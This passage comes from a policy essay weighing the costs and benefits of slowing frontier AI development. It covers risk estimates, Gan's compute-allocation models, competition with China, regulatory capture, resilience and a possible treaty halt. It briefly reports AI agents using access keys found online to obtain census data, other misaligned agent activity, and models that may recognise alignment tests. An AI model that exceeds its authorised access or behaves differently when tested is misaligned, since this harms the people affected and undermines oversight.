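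### Disputed odds and permanent losses

Estimates of the risk differ so much that the test can give almost any answer. The AI Futures Project uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in a worked example. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, thinks the fears are overblown and "becoming a panic".

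Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and an oversight measure reduces the risk by a tenth, whatever its size. The measure is worth $750 billion if the risk is 75 percent, $100 billion if it is 10 percent, and $1 million if it is one in a million. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so nobody can determine the risk by counting past cases.

The loss is no easier to value. If a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people and each life counted for $10 million, the loss would be $80,000 trillion, and the $1 billion delay would break even if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 80 million. At that valuation, almost any precaution would seem justified, even one whose effect is a guess. The same arithmetic would also justify rejecting the precaution if someone could show a 1 in 80 million chance that it would cause such a catastrophe.

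The risk of permanent losses can also justify delaying a run whose expected benefits exceed its expected losses, because a company can restart a postponed run but nobody can undo an extinction. Suppose a run would bring $1.5 trillion in benefits and is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 20 percent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $1 trillion, so going ahead has an expected net gain of $500 billion. If six months of tests, costing $100 billion, would reveal which kind of run it is, the company could cancel a dangerous one, and the expected net gain would rise to $650 billion. Waiting is therefore the better choice, provided that the tests can tell the two kinds apart.

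Delay can cause permanent losses too. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If delaying AI-assisted medicine by a year caused 10 million deaths, the delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 0.125 percentage points (1 in 800) to save as many lives as it lost, counting only the 8 billion people alive today.

### Gan's model of safety research

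All these calculations depend on an estimate of how much a measure lowers the risk. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, derives one in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) from an economic model of a single AI company. The model covers an 18-month takeoff, which begins when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. The company's computing power doubles every six months, and the company divides it among making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers.

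The danger in any month follows from a short formula:

danger = (a + b × v) × e^(−S)

Here a is the danger of having models at the current level in use, b is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and v is the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers from then on. Gan sets the numbers so that a company at full speed has a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI during the takeoff. The table shows what happens when the company moves compute from customers to safety and leaves capability research unchanged.

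| Policy | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| One constant shift | 50% | 15% | 35% | 58% |
| Extra safety for the first 12 months | 50% | 26%, then 5% | 24%, then 45% | 52% |
| Safety share falling in stages | 50% | Over a third at first, 5% after 15 months | The rest | 51% |

Each of these shifts reduces the services customers receive during the takeoff by 11.5 percent, or about two months' worth. Early safety work achieves more because it protects everything that comes later, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Customers also lose less early on, when the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips.

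The last policy reduces a starting risk of 25 percent to 14 percent. This result does not independently support the first, because the starting risk is an input and the policy removes about half of the accumulated danger in both cases.

That makes the model more useful for the cost test than readers might expect from its alarming figures. If customers value a company's services at $50 billion a year, two months of those services are worth about $9 billion. A policy that costs this much and halves the risk of a $10 trillion loss is worthwhile if the starting risk is above roughly 0.2 percent. People who disagree about whether the risk is 75 or 5 percent could still agree on this policy. If the policy removed only 5 percent of the risk, the threshold would rise to nearly 2 percent.

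The result therefore depends heavily on how productive safety research is. Gan bases his estimate of this productivity on the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety cases would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and assumes such a regime works like a 12-month pause at the start. This implies that a year of ordinary safety work, using 5 percent of the company's compute, removes almost two-thirds of all later danger. The model also assumes that lessons from weak models apply fully to strong ones.

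The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. In a variant where the danger continues, the constant shift leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. The model also leaves out how rivals would respond and treats the company's computing power as fixed in advance, whatever the rules.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who promises both a monthly risk limit of about 1 percent and a delay of no more than a year. Without safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the paper assumes, no division of compute can keep both promises. One policy that needs productivity only slightly above this minimum leaves an 8 percent risk, but customers get nothing for two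 years. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a regulator cannot know whether both promises can be kept.

The compute needed for oversight need not come from what serves customers. Taking it from capability research delays better models, but Gan finds that this harms customers less than cutting the compute that serves them when research uses more than about 64 percent of the total. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that served free users, but the figure supports a compute cap, which takes compute from research first.

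### Would China overtake?

A country that slows its own companies may lose its lead, and most American critics of pacing worry about losing it to China. Parrack replies that the US lead in research is only a few months, but its nine-to-one advantage in computing power will last for years. A leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The US laboratory could give up some of that speed and still keep pace.

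The American laboratory has enough of a compute advantage to keep pace with the Chinese one under a moderate cap on the share of compute it spends on research, but not under every cap now being discussed. Suppose both laboratories would normally spend 66 percent of their compute on research, the uncapped figure in Dean and Larsen's example. If the American laboratory were capped at about 19 percent, the two would have equal research compute. At 15 percent, its research would be about 11 percent slower than the Chinese laboratory's, if speed varies with the square root of compute.

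Parrack also argues that pacing may not slow development much overall, because OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to forced pauses, failed runs and a cancelled release. Pacing would also give American companies time to secure models that China could otherwise steal. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would slow China, whose companies would have less to copy. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

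Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail: China might pool its compute when American companies cannot, export controls on chips might break down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Pooling would matter a great deal, because four Chinese laboratories of equal size would together have slightly more compute than the leading American one.

A badly chosen rule could also make the world less safe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a racing rival to the model, which raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe at full speed to 80 percent. A monthly risk limit lowers the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent but raises the worldwide risk to 97 percent. Making researchers use older models, as a waiting period does, raises the worldwide risk to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, so the rival catches up just when the models are most dangerous.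 Limiting research to 5 percent of compute and giving 25 percent to safety spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the worldwide risk to 41 percent.

These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, even the best of these rules leaves an 86 percent risk. The model is more useful as a reason to examine when a rule would slow the leader than as a source of exact percentages.

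### Fixed costs and rules written by incumbents

Sacks calls Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape regulation to suit themselves. He wrote that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

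If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04 percent of revenue from a company earning $50 billion, 4 percent from one earning $500 million and 40 percent from one earning $50 million. Anthropic's proposed financial tests would normally exempt the last company, so most makers of small custom models would pay nothing. Sacks's argument is stronger against a law that tests only compute, since the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost only about $14 million.

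Sacks also objects that this threshold is about 100 times below the compute of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training compute suggests that the gap is much smaller for many strong models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates usually reply that small models are risky because people can download them and remove their safeguards. Exempting small developers answers the complaint about cost but doesn't reduce that risk.

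Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse but points out that Anthropic is winning that race while preparing to sell shares. Karpf argues that the industry should not police itself, even if Amodei is sincere. Twelve days after the article appeared, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Gan, they promised internal monitoring, independent auditors and oversight by a board committee, but did not specify how much compute they would devote to safety.

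A percentage cap has a subtler bias, because if every large company may use 15 percent of its chips for research, the one with the most chips keeps its advantage. To remedy both kinds of capture, someone other than the leading companies should set the numbers and choose the auditors, as California's AB 1 would do for embedded evaluators.

### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think much of this debate focuses on the wrong thing. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations can change. A new drug still needs clinical trials, for example, however quickly AI discovers it. Two of them compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*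 (2025).

They criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics for focusing on capability. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want much more effort to go into what they call the most neglected defence, resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it, although expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced in the first trials.

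Resilience has an advantage when its burden is weighed against the risk, because it is useful even if the catastrophe never comes. For example, secure computers also protect a hospital from ordinary criminals. Resilience also protects against models that no regulator covers, including foreign and downloaded ones.

The incidents of 2026 partly support this argument and partly weaken it. According to Parrack, OpenAI's agents obtained US census data with access keys they found online, and better ordinary security could have prevented that. But no institution had to adopt the agents for this to happen. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Slow adoption delays the benefits of AI and some of its harms, such as lost jobs, but does little to delay break-ins by AI agents.

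Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. Slowing AI development and building resilience therefore compete mainly for money and political attention. A country that needs five years to secure its hospitals and power stations has more reason to want slower AI development, as long as it uses the time for that work.

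### When good management is not enough

Other critics think the measures discussed so far are all too little. Mowshowitz uses the phrase "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" for the belief that competent and moderately cautious developers can make the risks of AI acceptable. In Amodei's view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well researchers can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

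Mowshowitz agrees that carelessness can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But he complains that Amodei asserts the rest instead of arguing for it. He adds that Amodei has to believe it, because nothing else would justify building frontier models to set rivals a good example.

Careful management of AI development cannot make up for not knowing how to align superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Suppose carelessness adds 5 percentage points to the risk from superintelligence, and unsolved alignment adds 30. Perfect management would remove only the 5. In that case, an elaborate system of assessments could even do harm by making an intolerable risk look controlled.

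Some people inside the companies say much the same about the state of the science. Hubinger has said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote in a November memo that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at the two companies want to stop training new frontier models entirely.

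If these critics are right, only a halt is proportionate, which is why Scher and colleagues want a treaty banning large training runs. Gan's work gives this view some support. If both countries pause for 36 months and continue safety research, the worldwide chance of catastrophe during the scenario is 2.3 percent, compared with 80 percent if they race.

The pause is hard to sustain because both countries' computing power keeps growing. Each month, a country that cheated could reach the frontier faster, leaving inspectors less time to respond. In Gan's main example, monitoring that deters cheating becomes too expensive after 18.9 months, about half the length of the 36-month pause that produced the low risk. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. The example relies on assumed values for what each government gains and loses, so the exact figures mean little, but any long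 pause would face the same problem.

Amodei's objection to the pause proposed in 2023, that researchers had no models worth studying, is much weaker against a halt now because researchers could keep working with existing models. But a method that works on those models might still fail on superintelligence, in which case neither careful development nor a pause of a few years would be enough.

### What each side would have to show

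| Position | What its supporters would have to show |
|---|---|
| Pacing would let China win | That a paced US industry would do research more slowly than China's, even after counting what China copies |
| Oversight protects incumbents | That companies just above the thresholds pay enough to abandon frontier work or sell to a larger rival |
| Resilience should come first | That defenders can stop a fast attack by AI agents, and that losing control of a model would be recoverable |
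| Careful management is enough | That alignment methods tested on one generation of models predict how a much stronger one behaves |
| Only a halt is proportionate | That inspectors would catch a secret project in time, and that research during the halt would make it safer to resume |

Some of this evidence is obtainable. Companies can record what compliance costs them, and security teams can stage attacks on power stations and hospitals to time the response. Developers can also write down how they expect the next model to behave in alignment tests and compare this with the results, although the comparison would be unreliable if the model recognised the tests. Gan lists four quantities that anyone testing the economic model would have to measure. Companies can already track three: research compute, use by customers and progress in capability. Nobody yet knows how to measure the fourth, which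 is how much a given piece of safety work lowers the danger, and every estimate of the value of delay depends on it.
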